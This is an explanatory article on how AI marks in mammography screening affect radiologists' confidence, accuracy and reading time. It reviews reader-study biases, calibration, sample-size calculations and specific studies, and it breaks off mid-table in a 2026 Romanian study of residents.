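# AI Prompts in Cancer Screening: Radiologist Confidence, Accuracy and Reading Time

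## How screening images are read and what an AI prompt adds

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a medical image and marks the places it rates as suspicious. Each mark is a prompt, which the radiologist then assesses. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, which SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* describes as the first commercial CAD system for mammograms. Early CAD searched for features that engineers had defined, and large cohort studies linked it to more recalls but no increase in cancers found. Current products use deep learning, which derives its own patterns from large sets of images.

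Most of the evidence on prompts comes from breast screening, which offers mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to women without symptoms. What a prompt can add there depends on how people read the images without it.

### From the X-ray to the recall decision

A radiographer compresses each breast between two plates and takes one low-dose X-ray from top to bottom (the craniocaudal view) and another at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view), giving four images in total. Each image flattens all the tissue in the path of the X-rays into a single plane, so normal tissue can hide a tumour or look like one. The second angle helps the reader tell tumours from overlapping normal tissue.

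The reader looks for masses, distorted tissue, asymmetries between the breasts and calcifications, which are clusters of tiny white deposits. The reader also compares the images with any earlier mammograms, because a suspicious spot that has not changed for years is less worrying than a new one. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, notes that false alarms are most common at a woman's first screen, when there are no earlier images for comparison.

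In the Dutch programme, which Gommers describes in detail, two radiologists assess every examination independently within a day or two. Each grades each breast on BI-RADS, a standard American reporting scale. Grades 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) do not lead to recall. Grades 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suspicious) do, as does 0, which is for images that do not allow a judgement. If the two radiologists disagree, one of them looks again and either recalls the woman or passes the case to a third radiologist. Recall means more imaging at a hospital and, if a suspicious finding remains, a biopsy.

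Practice differs in other countries. Under the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, two people must read every mammogram. Both can be specially trained radiographers, but a third reader who arbitrates alone must be at consultant level. At most English centres, the second reader can see the first reader's decision. In Norway, the two readers cannot see each other's decisions, and a consensus meeting reviews every examination that either reader rated above the lowest of five levels of suspicion. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

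A second reader finds more cancers and raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 screens. The first radiologist recalled 3.0% of the women and found 616 cancers. The second recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer, which is six or seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Arbitration can reduce the false alarms. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of consensus meetings at one unit in Northern Ireland. The meetings covered 815 women with discordant findings, and the unit recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers. The other 503 returned to routine screening, so any cancers among them would be found only later. An AI prompt probably has more potential to help a radiologist who reads alone than a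 pair who already check each other.

### How many cancers screening finds

NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. Recall and detection rates vary with policy. In older data compiled by Gommers, the Stockholm programme recalled 23 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in 3.4, Norway recalled 34 and found 5.9, and England recalled 42 and found 8.8. Stockholm invites women from the age of 40, when breast cancer is rarer, and England leaves three years between screens, which gives more tumours time to appear. American radiologists recall far more women, and Gommers suggests this is partly because they fear lawsuits over missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes one study from three American academic sites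 where radiologists recalled 118 women per 1,000 and found 5.9 cancers before they had AI.

The Dutch figures for 2024 allow a fuller count. The programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 20,002 and found 6,303 cancers. About 2,200 women a year receive a breast cancer diagnosis within two years of a negative screen. Scaled to 10,000 women, that gives:

| | Breast cancer | No breast cancer | Total |
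|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 72 | 157 | 229 |
| Not recalled | 25 | 9,746 | 9,771 |
| Total | 97 | 9,903 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, here 72 of 97, or 74%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall, here 9,746 of 9,903, or 98.4%. The other 25 women with cancer had interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The true number of interval cancers is probably a little higher, since Dutch women waited 28 months on average between screens and the count stops at 24 months. The count also excludes cancers that readers missed in one screening round and found in the next.

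Every reader has a level of suspicion above which they recall a woman for further tests. Lowering it catches more cancers, which raises sensitivity, but also recalls more healthy women, which lowers specificity. A prompt could therefore raise sensitivity just by making readers quicker to recall, without making them better at telling cancer from normal tissue. Specificity would then fall, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

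### Overlooked or dismissed

Readers miss visible cancers either because they do not notice the tumour or because they notice it and judge it harmless. Much of what researchers know about this comes from recording eye movements. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. They argued that the recordings could separate three types of error. In a "search" error, the eyes never rest on the target. In a "recognition" error, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In a "decision" error, the reader studies the spot at length but does not report it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that researchers have traditionally thought these errors about equally common, in breast images as elsewhere. On that estimate, about two-thirds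 of misses are search or recognition errors, in which the reader fails to notice the tumour.

Other estimates divide the misses differently. When the FDA (1998) approved the ImageChecker, it estimated that American screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found, and that half of those missed were overlooked and half had features that looked benign. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, used British test sets of deliberately difficult cases, which about 700 readers completed in each round. The readers missed 16% of the cancers, reporting 11.45% as normal and 4.12% as benign. Some readers may have noticed a spot and still judged it normal, so the 11.45% may overstate how many cancers went unseen.

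A mark helps most clearly when the reader has overlooked a cancer, because it draws attention to a place they had passed over. If the reader has already examined the spot and dismissed it, the mark offers only a contrary opinion, and the reader has to decide how much weight to give it.

Many interval cancers fall into neither group, because the tumour grew after the screen or did not show on the image. Gommers cites studies in which 17% to 58% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram, and 14% to 35% were classed as missed. If the second range holds for the Dutch table, better reading should have caught about four to nine of the 25. Dutch readers also go through about 140 examinations for each cancer found, and people overlook rare targets more often than common ones.

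### Tomosynthesis and the synthesized mammogram

Digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT) takes X-rays from several angles and computes a stack of thin slices for each view. The reader scrolls through the slices with less overlapping tissue in the way. Overlap matters most in dense breasts, where glandular tissue can hide a tumour. *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)* puts the sensitivity of ordinary digital mammography at 70% to 90% overall and as low as 48% to 64% in women with dense breasts.

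Tomosynthesis slices take longer to read and are harder to interpret, and Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, say this is why adoption has been slow. The slices also don't show the whole breast in a single picture. A synthesized mammogram, a flat image computed from the slices, does so without the extra radiation of a separate flat X-ray. In one pooled estimate in *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, tomosynthesis with a synthesized image detected 1.38 times as many cancers as digital mammography (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.54). Evidence on recall is less settled. For tomosynthesis added to a flat mammogram, one review found a recall ratio of 1.13 and another found 0.72.

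Readers still miss lesions in tomosynthesis, so there are still lesions for an AI prompt to point out. In an eye-tracking study summarised in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, readers missed small calcifications about equally through search and recognition errors, while their errors on masses were mainly recognition errors. Prompts can take more than one form. Schiaffino and colleagues describe an algorithm that extracts a suspicious lesion from its slice and blends it into the synthesized 2D image, which then serves as the prompt.

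### What the software delivers

For example, Transpara 2.1.0, which the FDA (2024) cleared in November, marks suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions on the image and gives each mark a region score from 1 to 100. It also links marks of the same spot in different views. It scores the whole examination from 1 to 10 or labels it low, intermediate or elevated. MammoScreen 3, which the FDA (2024) cleared in August, scores each finding, each breast and the whole case from 1 to 10. The case score is the highest finding score, so one mistaken mark can raise the score of an otherwise normal examination.

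Neither kind of score is a probability of cancer. A score of 7 out of 10 ranks an examination as more suspicious than a 6, but it does not mean that seven in ten women with that score have cancer.

The software marks only the regions that score above a threshold, so an unmarked image may still contain regions with lower scores. The manufacturer of Transpara tested three thresholds on 5,730 2D mammograms, 750 of them with cancer. The software correctly located 97.4% of the cancers at 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80%, and 80.8% at 97%. Among the 9,903 women without cancer in the Dutch table, it would flag nearly 3,000 at 70% specificity and about 300 at 97%. Sensitivity would probably be lower for the cancers that matter most here, the ones human readers miss, because the cancers in the test set had already been proven by biopsy and had a median diameter of about 16 mm.

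Clinics with the same software may see different prompts because, according to the FDA summary, workstation makers decide how the prompts are displayed. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists features of the marks that may affect how well a clinician performs, including their size, shape, outline and number, and whether they appear during or after the first look.

### Four ways into the reading

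Screening services can use the same scores in very different ways.

A *second-read prompt* appears only after the reader has formed an opinion. With the ImageChecker, the radiologist read the films in the usual way, then switched on the marks and went back to the marked areas. The Dutch programme has a human equivalent, in which the radiographer who takes the images can mark a finding, and the mark appears if the radiologist has decided not to recall.

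A *concurrent prompt* is visible from the moment the reader opens the examination. The term has a looser meaning in product documents. The FDA cleared Transpara for "concurrent" use, but under the clearance summary the physician may consult the software before, during or after looking at the images, so a buyer cannot tell from the label when the marks will appear.

*Triage* uses the examination score to decide how many people read the images. In one Danish simulation, the software would have classified the lowest-scoring examinations as normal with no human reader. Under *replacement*, the software takes the place of one of two readers, and a human settles any disagreement. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* compares two versions of replacement, one in which the software's result is final whenever it matches the first reader's, and another in which it is final only when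 both are against recall.

Only second-read and concurrent prompts are prompting in the proper sense, because they show a mark to a person who then decides. Triage and replacement change who reads the images, and a programme can adopt either without showing anyone a mark. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, hold that radiologists may overrule findings marked by AI without explaining why in the report.

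Trials often combine triage with prompts. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, examinations with an AI score of 1 to 7 went to one radiologist without AI marks, those with 8 or 9 to one radiologist with marks, and those with 10 to two radiologists with marks. Any gain in such a trial comes from the whole arrangement, and the marks may account for much of it or very little, so vendors can't cite it as proof that prompts help. Of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, only two tested concurrent prompts on their own.

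An AI prompt marks a spot on the image, which may lead the reader to a cancer they would otherwise have missed. If the reader has already seen the spot, the mark may make them more or less confident, rightly or wrongly. Prompts may shorten the search, or lengthen it if the reader has to check and reject a series of false marks. They may also add nothing beyond what the earlier mammogram or the synthesized image already provides.

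## How to test whether a prompt helps: confidence, accuracy and time

A prompt can improve a radiologist's confidence, accuracy or reading time while worsening another, so a test has to measure each separately. Confidence needs the most care because papers use the word for three different things.

### Three meanings of confidence

Some papers use "confidence" to mean certainty, or how sure the reader is that a decision is right. In *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy*, Carney, Bogart and colleagues asked 119 American radiologists whether they would recall each woman in a test set, and then how confident they were, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very". On this scale, a radiologist can be very confident that a mammogram shows cancer or very confident that it is normal.

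Other papers use "confidence" to mean a malignancy rating, which is the reader's estimate of how likely cancer is. On the five-level Norwegian scale, for example, a radiologist who is certain that a breast is healthy gives it the lowest rating, 1. If a prompt helps the reader settle on 1 instead of 2 for a healthy woman, the reader has become more certain, but a paper that labels these ratings "confidence" would report that confidence fell.

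"Confidence" can also mean trust in the tool. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, 25 of 47 would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain and four had little trust. One respondent trusted the software on easy cases but less so when the breast tissue was hard to assess. A radiologist who distrusts the software can still be sure of a particular decision, so anyone who reads that "AI increased confidence" should check what the participants were asked.

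### Malignancy ratings and the AUC

Researchers use malignancy ratings to draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose a radiologist has rated every examination in a test set from 1 to 5. Recalling only the women rated 5 gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, recalling those rated 4 as well gives another, and so on down the scale. The ROC curve plots these pairs and joins them, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis.

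The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random cancer case has a higher rating than a random normal case, with a tie counting as half. In an invented example, three cancers are rated 5, 4 and 2, and four normal cases are rated 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives 12 pairs of one cancer and one normal case. The cancers rated 5 and 4 each outrank all four normal cases, which adds 8. The cancer rated 2 outranks two normal cases, ties with one and ranks below one, which adds 2.5. The AUC is 10.5 divided by 12, or 0.875. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every cancer outranks every normal case.

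The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it does not change if a prompt merely makes a reader more willing to recall patients. It rises only if the prompt leads the reader to rate cancers higher relative to normal cases.

Much of the area under the ROC curve lies at false-alarm rates that no screening programme would accept. The basic version also gives full credit to a reader who rates a woman with cancer highly because of the wrong spot, although variants of the curve take location into account. The FDA recommends an ROC measure in the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Sensitivity and specificity should come from an explicit decision to recall or not, while the ROC ratings can use a finer scale of 7 or 100 points. A coarse scale provides little information in screening. In Norway, for example, radiologists give the lowest of five scores in about 95%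 of readings.

### Calibration

Calibration of confidence is how closely a reader's stated confidence matches how often the reader is right. If a well-calibrated radiologist reports being 90% certain of each of 100 decisions, about 90 of them should be correct. Neither malignancy ratings nor the AUC can measure calibration of confidence, because neither measures how certain readers are of their decisions.

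The following numbers are invented. A radiologist makes 100 decisions without prompts and 100 with them, and gets 86 right each time.

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident decisions | 70 | 88 |
| of which right | 66 (94%) | 79 (90%) |
| of which wrong | 4 | 9 |
| Less confident decisions | 30 | 12 |
| of which right | 20 (67%) | 7 (58%) |
| All right decisions | 86 | 86 |

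A paper could truthfully report that prompts raised the share of highly confident decisions from 70% to 88% with no loss of accuracy, even if the number of decisions that were highly confident but wrong rose from four to nine out of 100. In effect, 18 decisions moved from "less confident" to "highly confident", and only 13 of those were right.

Confident errors matter because doubt makes a radiologist look again or ask a colleague. In the test by Carney and colleagues, radiologists' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When a woman had cancer, radiologists who were very confident were 1.32 times as likely to have recalled her as those who were neutral. When a woman did not have cancer, the very confident radiologists were about half as likely as the neutral ones to have raised a false alarm. If a prompt made radiologists confident about everything, their confidence would no longer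 be a guide to their accuracy.

Higher confidence can also be an improvement when accuracy stays the same. If 17 of the 18 decisions in the example had been right, 94% of the highly confident decisions would still have been correct. Nine of the 14 errors would have been among the 12 remaining doubtful decisions, so a colleague could have caught most of the errors by checking only those 12.

Calibration got worse with AI in a study of dental X-rays. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists judged how far tooth decay had advanced. Without AI, all three groups were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With AI, their confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike. The gap narrowed among students and general dentists but stayed clearer among radiologists.

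### The usual reader study

Most evidence on prompts comes from reader studies, in which several radiologists interpret the same selected examinations with and without the software. The researchers already know from biopsies and follow-up which women had cancer. When every reader interprets every case both ways, differences between readers and between cases largely cancel out, so the study needs fewer readers and cases.

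Two study designs are common. In a sequential study, which suits second-read prompts, the radiologist commits to an opinion, then sees the marks and may revise it. Haygood and Evans (2018), in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, give a 2010 timing study of CAD as an example. In a crossover study, which suits concurrent prompts, the radiologist reads half the cases with marks and half without, waits some weeks, then rereads them with the conditions swapped. Anything unusual about one session then affects both conditions equally.

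The sequential arrangement is biased because the reading with prompts is always a second look, and a radiologist might change some answers on a second look even without software. Readers who know that help is coming may also be less thorough the first time, which would exaggerate the benefit. To counter this, the FDA suggests leaving some cases unmarked and letting readers learn which ones only after they commit to a first answer. Some studies lack such a control, including *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, where residents' confidence changed about twice as often as their classifications.

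### How reader studies mislead

Studies that avoid the second-look problem often have everyone read without the software first and with it later. Any memory of the cases then helps only the readings done with the software. Haygood, a radiologist, describes taking part in a study that compared two ways of viewing chest X-rays. In the second session, Haygood found two nodules on one image, recognised the image, remembered three nodules and kept looking until the third turned up. Practice has a similar effect, since readers get quicker as they become used to the test and its display. Haygood and Evans recommend that half the readers start with each condition, and that the cases appear in a different order each time.

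The gap between sessions, called the washout, can also be too short. Haygood and Evans describe a researcher, Kallergi, whose two readers interpreted the same thyroid cancer scans twice within two days and insisted they remembered nothing. The two sets of results were similar, but when the readers interpreted the scans again a month later, the third set differed significantly from both. The FDA advises at least four weeks, which fits evidence that most forgetting happens in the first month. No gap is long enough for every image, because some are much easier to remember than others. Haygood once recognised a striking bone tumour after four years, but has also dictated a second report on a normal chest X-ray straight after the first.

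Test sets also contain a much higher share of cancers than real screening does. In the Dutch programme, there is about one cancer for every 100 women. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* used 20 cancers in 200 cases, and *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese study from 2026, used 21 in 40. Researchers add cancers because a realistic mix would take tens of thousands of readings. But readers soon notice that cancer is common and become more willing to recall women.

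*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a test of whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The researchers slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of examinations showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the 100 cases as a single set in a laboratory. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Rarity may not fully explain the difference, because in the laboratory the radiologists also knew that they were in a study.

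Radiologists may read differently when they know they are being tested, since no patient gets a letter or a biopsy because of a test reading. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read a mix of mammograms they had already interpreted in the clinic and others they had not. On average they did better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another. A prompt tested only in the laboratory may therefore correct errors that the same radiologists would not make at work.

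### A test set in which half the women had cancer

Several of these problems appear together in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024). It used 758 screening examinations from Karolinska University Hospital, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Three radiologists double-read the examinations and settled flagged cases by consensus, first without AI and then, after six weeks, with it. Nobody told them what proportion of the women had cancer.

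The AI product, Lunit's Insight MMG, showed a score for each breast and marked any spot that scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers used a cut-off of 40 to turn the software's scores into yes-or-no results. An earlier study had chosen that cut-off to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The researchers could also compare all the results with the hospital's original screening decisions.

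| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |
| AI alone, cut-off 40 | 69% | 96% | 2.2 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), is calculated here from the other two. It estimates how well a reader separates cancer from normal tissue, whatever their threshold for recall. It equals z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The calculation assumes that a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve among both healthy women and women with cancer, so small differences in d′ mean little.

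Without AI, the study readers found far more of the cancers than the original radiologists had, but also raised far more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised that cancer was common and unintentionally lowered their threshold. This probably explains part of the difference, but a lower threshold alone would have left d′ roughly unchanged. Instead, d′ fell from 2.4 to 1.3, which means the study readers were also worse at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without. They had no earlier mammograms, biopsy histories or reported symptoms to go on, and nothing depended on their answers.

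The study's high false-alarm rate makes the benefit of AI hard to judge. Specificity rose from 67% to 86% with AI, but the hospital had achieved 98% without it. Applied to the 9,903 women without cancer in the Dutch table, the study's error rates would mean about 3,200 false alarms without AI and 1,400 with it, compared with about 157 at the original Karolinska rate. Much of the improvement with AI came from reducing errors caused by the test itself.

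Sensitivity fell with AI. The readers found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found without it, a net loss of 23. Nearly all their changed readings went from suspicious to normal (168, against six in the other direction). Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the software pulled the readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. The figures fit that account, but the session with AI always came second, and nobody reread the cases without AI to show how much would have changed anyway. Only three readers took part, two of whom co-wrote the paper.

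An enriched set also changes how often a flag is correct. At the cut-off of 40, the software flagged 276 examinations, and 261 of them (95%) came from women with cancer. At the Dutch cancer rate, the same software would flag about 460 of every 10,000 women, and about 67 of those (15%) would have cancer. A reader who trusts every flag will do well in the test and badly in the clinic, so an enriched study can't show how much radiologists should trust a flag in practice, or how certain it should make them.

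### What the clock measures

Mean reading time in the Swedish study fell 38% with AI, from 21 to 13 seconds. The readers started a stopwatch when the images appeared and stopped it when they decided whether to flag the examination, so the times exclude describing findings and writing the assessment. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which reading time rose from 63 to 72 seconds with AI. They suggest the difference may come from how and when the software showed its results.

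Whether the measured time includes writing the report matters when the software changes how much there is to report. A mark may speed up the decision but add work afterwards if the radiologist has to measure the spot, describe it or explain why it is harmless. To estimate how many examinations a radiologist can finish in a day, a manager needs the time from the start of one examination to the start of the next.

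Automatic time stamps record reading time, but they also include interruptions such as phone calls and coffee breaks. Carney and colleagues dropped every reading longer than five minutes, which removed 11% of them, although fewer than 2% took that long in their supervised trial run. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a median reading time of 36 seconds in English data but a mean of 69, because a few very long readings raised the mean. Two papers can therefore report very different times for the same work, depending on which average and cut-off they use.

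The mix of cases also affects time, because readers spend longer on cancers that they find. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, the median reading time was 25 seconds for normal digital mammograms and 88 seconds for those on which the reader found a cancer. A prompt that saved 10 seconds on each cancer and added 3 seconds to each normal examination would save an average of 3.5 seconds per case in a test set with 50% cancers. In screening, with 1% cancers, it would add almost 3 seconds per case.

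### Why time is easier to prove than accuracy

Suppose that a programme finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women and hopes that prompts will raise this to 6. It randomly assigns women to readers with or without prompts. Researchers usually want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false positive only 5% of the time. The number of women needed in each arm is then

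n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.006, the answer is about 86,000 women per arm.

The trial must be large because cancers are rare and small counts vary a lot by chance. With 86,000 women in each arm, the programme would find, on average, 430 cancers without prompts and 516 with them. The difference of 86 would typically vary by about 31 in either direction, which is the square root of 430 + 516. The difference is therefore 2.8 times its typical random variation, just enough for the test. To detect an improvement half as large, from 5 to 5.5 per 1,000, the trial would need about 328,000 women per arm.

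Interval cancers are a better sign of whether screening has worked, but they are even rarer. The Dutch rate is about 2.5 per 1,000 women, and showing a fall to 2 per 1,000 would take about 141,000 women per arm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues drew their data from an English trial that tested whether cancer detection improved if the second reader worked through each batch in reverse order. Health Imaging reports that the trial had about 597,000 women in each arm, with detection rates of 0.87% and 0.88%. Even a trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference in detection rate of about 0.5 per 1,000 or more.

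Testing whether prompts save time requires far fewer readings than testing accuracy, because every examination provides a measurement, whether or not the woman has cancer. Suppose radiologists read the same examinations with and without prompts, and prompts save 5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds between examinations. The number of examinations needed is 7.85 × (30 ÷ 5)², or about 280. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, 280 ordinary screening examinations would include one or two cancers. A study of this size could therefore show that prompts save time while providing almost no information about whether readers miss more cancers.

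The figure of 280 is too low in practice, because readings by the same person resemble one another. In the trial by Skaane and colleagues, the median time for a normal digital mammogram ranged from 14 to 48 seconds across the eight radiologists. Having each radiologist read the same cases with and without prompts removes that difference in pace, but prompts may also help some readers more than others. Suppose the average saving differs between radiologists with a standard deviation of 7 seconds, so that some save 12 seconds and others lose 2. With 20 radiologists, each would then have to read about 62 examinations both ways, or some 1,200 in all, which is still far fewer than in a trial of cancer detection. With ten radiologists, no number of examinations would give 80% power, because ten people are too few to show what prompts do for radiologists in general.

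Accuracy studies can also be smaller if two teams read the same women's images, because only cancers that one team finds and the other misses count towards the difference. In the Norwegian trial, which compared tomosynthesis with digital mammography this way in 24,301 women, tomosynthesis readers found 55 cancers that digital mammography readers missed, and digital mammography readers found three that tomosynthesis readers missed. But a woman is treated if either team finds her cancer, so nobody learns whether it would have become an interval cancer under the other method alone.

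### Is faster reading worse?

If prompts make reading faster, radiologists may be wasting less effort, or they may be cutting their search short and missing more. Evidence on reading without prompts suggests that speed alone is not enough to tell which.

In the American test set, radiologists who viewed images for longer recalled more women, both with and without cancer. Carney and colleagues analysed 11,484 readings and found that each extra minute multiplied the chance of recalling a woman with cancer by 1.12. Among healthy women, it multiplied the chance of a false alarm by 1.42 when the radiologist was very confident and by 1.20 when the radiologist was not confident. If the extra time caused these recalls, it would lead to the detection of a few more cancers and to many more false alarms. But radiologists also look longer at images that worry them, so suspicion may explain much of the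 link. The result therefore does not show that reading faster would reduce mistakes.

Larger studies have followed the same readers as they speed up during a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 radiologists and other trained readers. Mean reading time fell from 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, while the cancer detection rate did not change significantly. In many of the trial's batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, which suggests that the changes did not occur simply because easier cases came later.

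Norwegian readers also sped up, with a slightly worse result. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, studied 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Median reading time fell from 35 seconds for the 10th examination in a batch to 23 seconds for the 150th. Adjusted specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, and sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. Backmann and colleagues estimated that shorter reading time accounted for only 17% of the fall in cancers found. Their sensitivity figure leaves out interval cancers, so it counts a cancer as missed only if the other reader caught it.

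Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain both results by a change of threshold. As a session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and become less willing to recall women, but they do not get worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. English readers spent longer on each case than Norwegian readers, so they may have had more time to spare. The explanation fits the data, though the two countries also differ in screening interval and in the women's risk. If it is right, the effect of reading faster depends on the reader's initial speed, and a prompt that saves 10 seconds could do harm in one programme but not in another.

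The average also hides the readings that matter most. Skaane and colleagues looked at 28 cancers with spiky or distorted outlines that showed up only on tomosynthesis and that one of the two tomosynthesis readers missed. Four radiologists who reviewed the images years later judged that all 28 should have been caught. In 13 of these cases, the reader who missed the cancer had spent less time on the examination than the median for a normal one. A useful mark on any of those 13 would probably have made the reading slower.

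## What prompts do to radiologists' confidence

Few studies have asked radiologists how confident they are in a decision both before and after seeing a prompt, and most of those found that confidence rose. But in one study from 2010, the rise came from a single reader. In the newer studies, readers saw the prompts only on a second look at the same images, which may raise confidence by itself.

### Five radiologists in 2010

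Tchou and colleagues (2010), in *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography*, studied five radiologists as they read 267 screening mammograms in their ordinary work, using CAD software that predated deep learning. The radiologist first read each examination with the software's marks hidden and recorded a recall decision and a confidence score from 1 to 10, then uncovered the marks and recorded both again. Reviewing the marks took 23 seconds on average, adding 19% to a reading time of about two minutes.

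Confidence changed in 59 of the 267 cases, rising in 38 and falling in 21. The recall decision changed in only five cases, or about one for every 20 minutes the radiologists spent reviewing marks. CAD lowered confidence without changing the decision in at least 16 cases.

Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of how clinics use CAD, cite the study as evidence that confidence rose more often than it fell. That is true of the total, but the results for individual readers look different:

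| | Confidence rose | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 24 | 1 |
| The other four readers | 14 | 20 |
| All five | 38 | 21 |

Without that one reader, confidence fell more often than it rose, 20 times against 14. With all five readers, it rose 38 times and fell 21. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 21 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which researchers would usually count as a real effect. For 20 to 14, the figure is about 39%. The 4% figure is valid only if the 59 changes were independent, but 25 of them came from one person's way of using the scale. Five readers are too few to show whether that person was unusual or whether one in five radiologists responds to CAD this way.

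The study also can't show whether the extra confidence was deserved, because 267 screening examinations normally include only one or two cancers.

In a survey from the same year, Masud and colleagues report that 65% of 257 American radiologists thought CAD reassured the person reading the mammogram, and 55% thought it improved cancer detection. At least one in ten therefore thought it was reassuring but did not think it improved detection. More of the radiologists thought that double reading by a colleague was reassuring (81%) and that it improved detection (74%), although nearly three-quarters did not use it for screening.

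### Ten residents in 2026

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* has far more readings. Ten radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) in Craiova, Romania, graded mammograms from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the scale that the Dutch programme also uses. Grade 3 means "probably benign", with a chance of cancer of 2% or less, and usually leads to another mammogram after about six months. Grade 4 means a chance above 2% but below 95%, and grade 5 means a chance of at least 95%. Both usually lead to a biopsy. The residents also scored how sure they were of each grade, from 1 to 5, because the grade itself records how suspicious a breast looks.

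The 112 examinations came from a diagnostic clinic. In 59, the woman had no symptoms. In the rest, a doctor had referred her because of symptoms or an abnormal ultrasound. The residents, who had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging, read both flat mammograms and tomosynthesis slices. They graded each breast separately, for a total of 2,230 readings. The software, BreastView, analysed only the flat mammograms. It marked suspicious regions and classed each breast as having no findings or findings of low, medium or high suspicion.

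In the first session, the residents read the images without the software. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with the software's output, along with their own earlier grades and confidence scores, which they could keep or change.

The radiologists changed the BI-RADS grade in 216 readings (9.7%), raising it in 125 and lowering it in 91. In 96 of these readings, the change crossed the line between grades 3 and 4, where a biopsy is considered. They changed their confidence in 429 readings (19.2%), raising it in 372 and lowering it in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Unlike the 2010 result, the rise in confidence does not seem to depend on a single reader. Rises still made up 87% of the confidence changes after adjustment for readings that share a reader or a breast (95% confidence interval 71% to 95%).

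In 325 of the readings, the resident kept the grade and changed only the confidence score. Whenever residents changed anything, they had to pick one of three reasons:

| Reason | Grade changed (216) | Only confidence changed (325) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked | 37% | 6% |
| They trusted the AI over their first judgement | 32% | 83% |
| Other or unclear | 31% | 11% |

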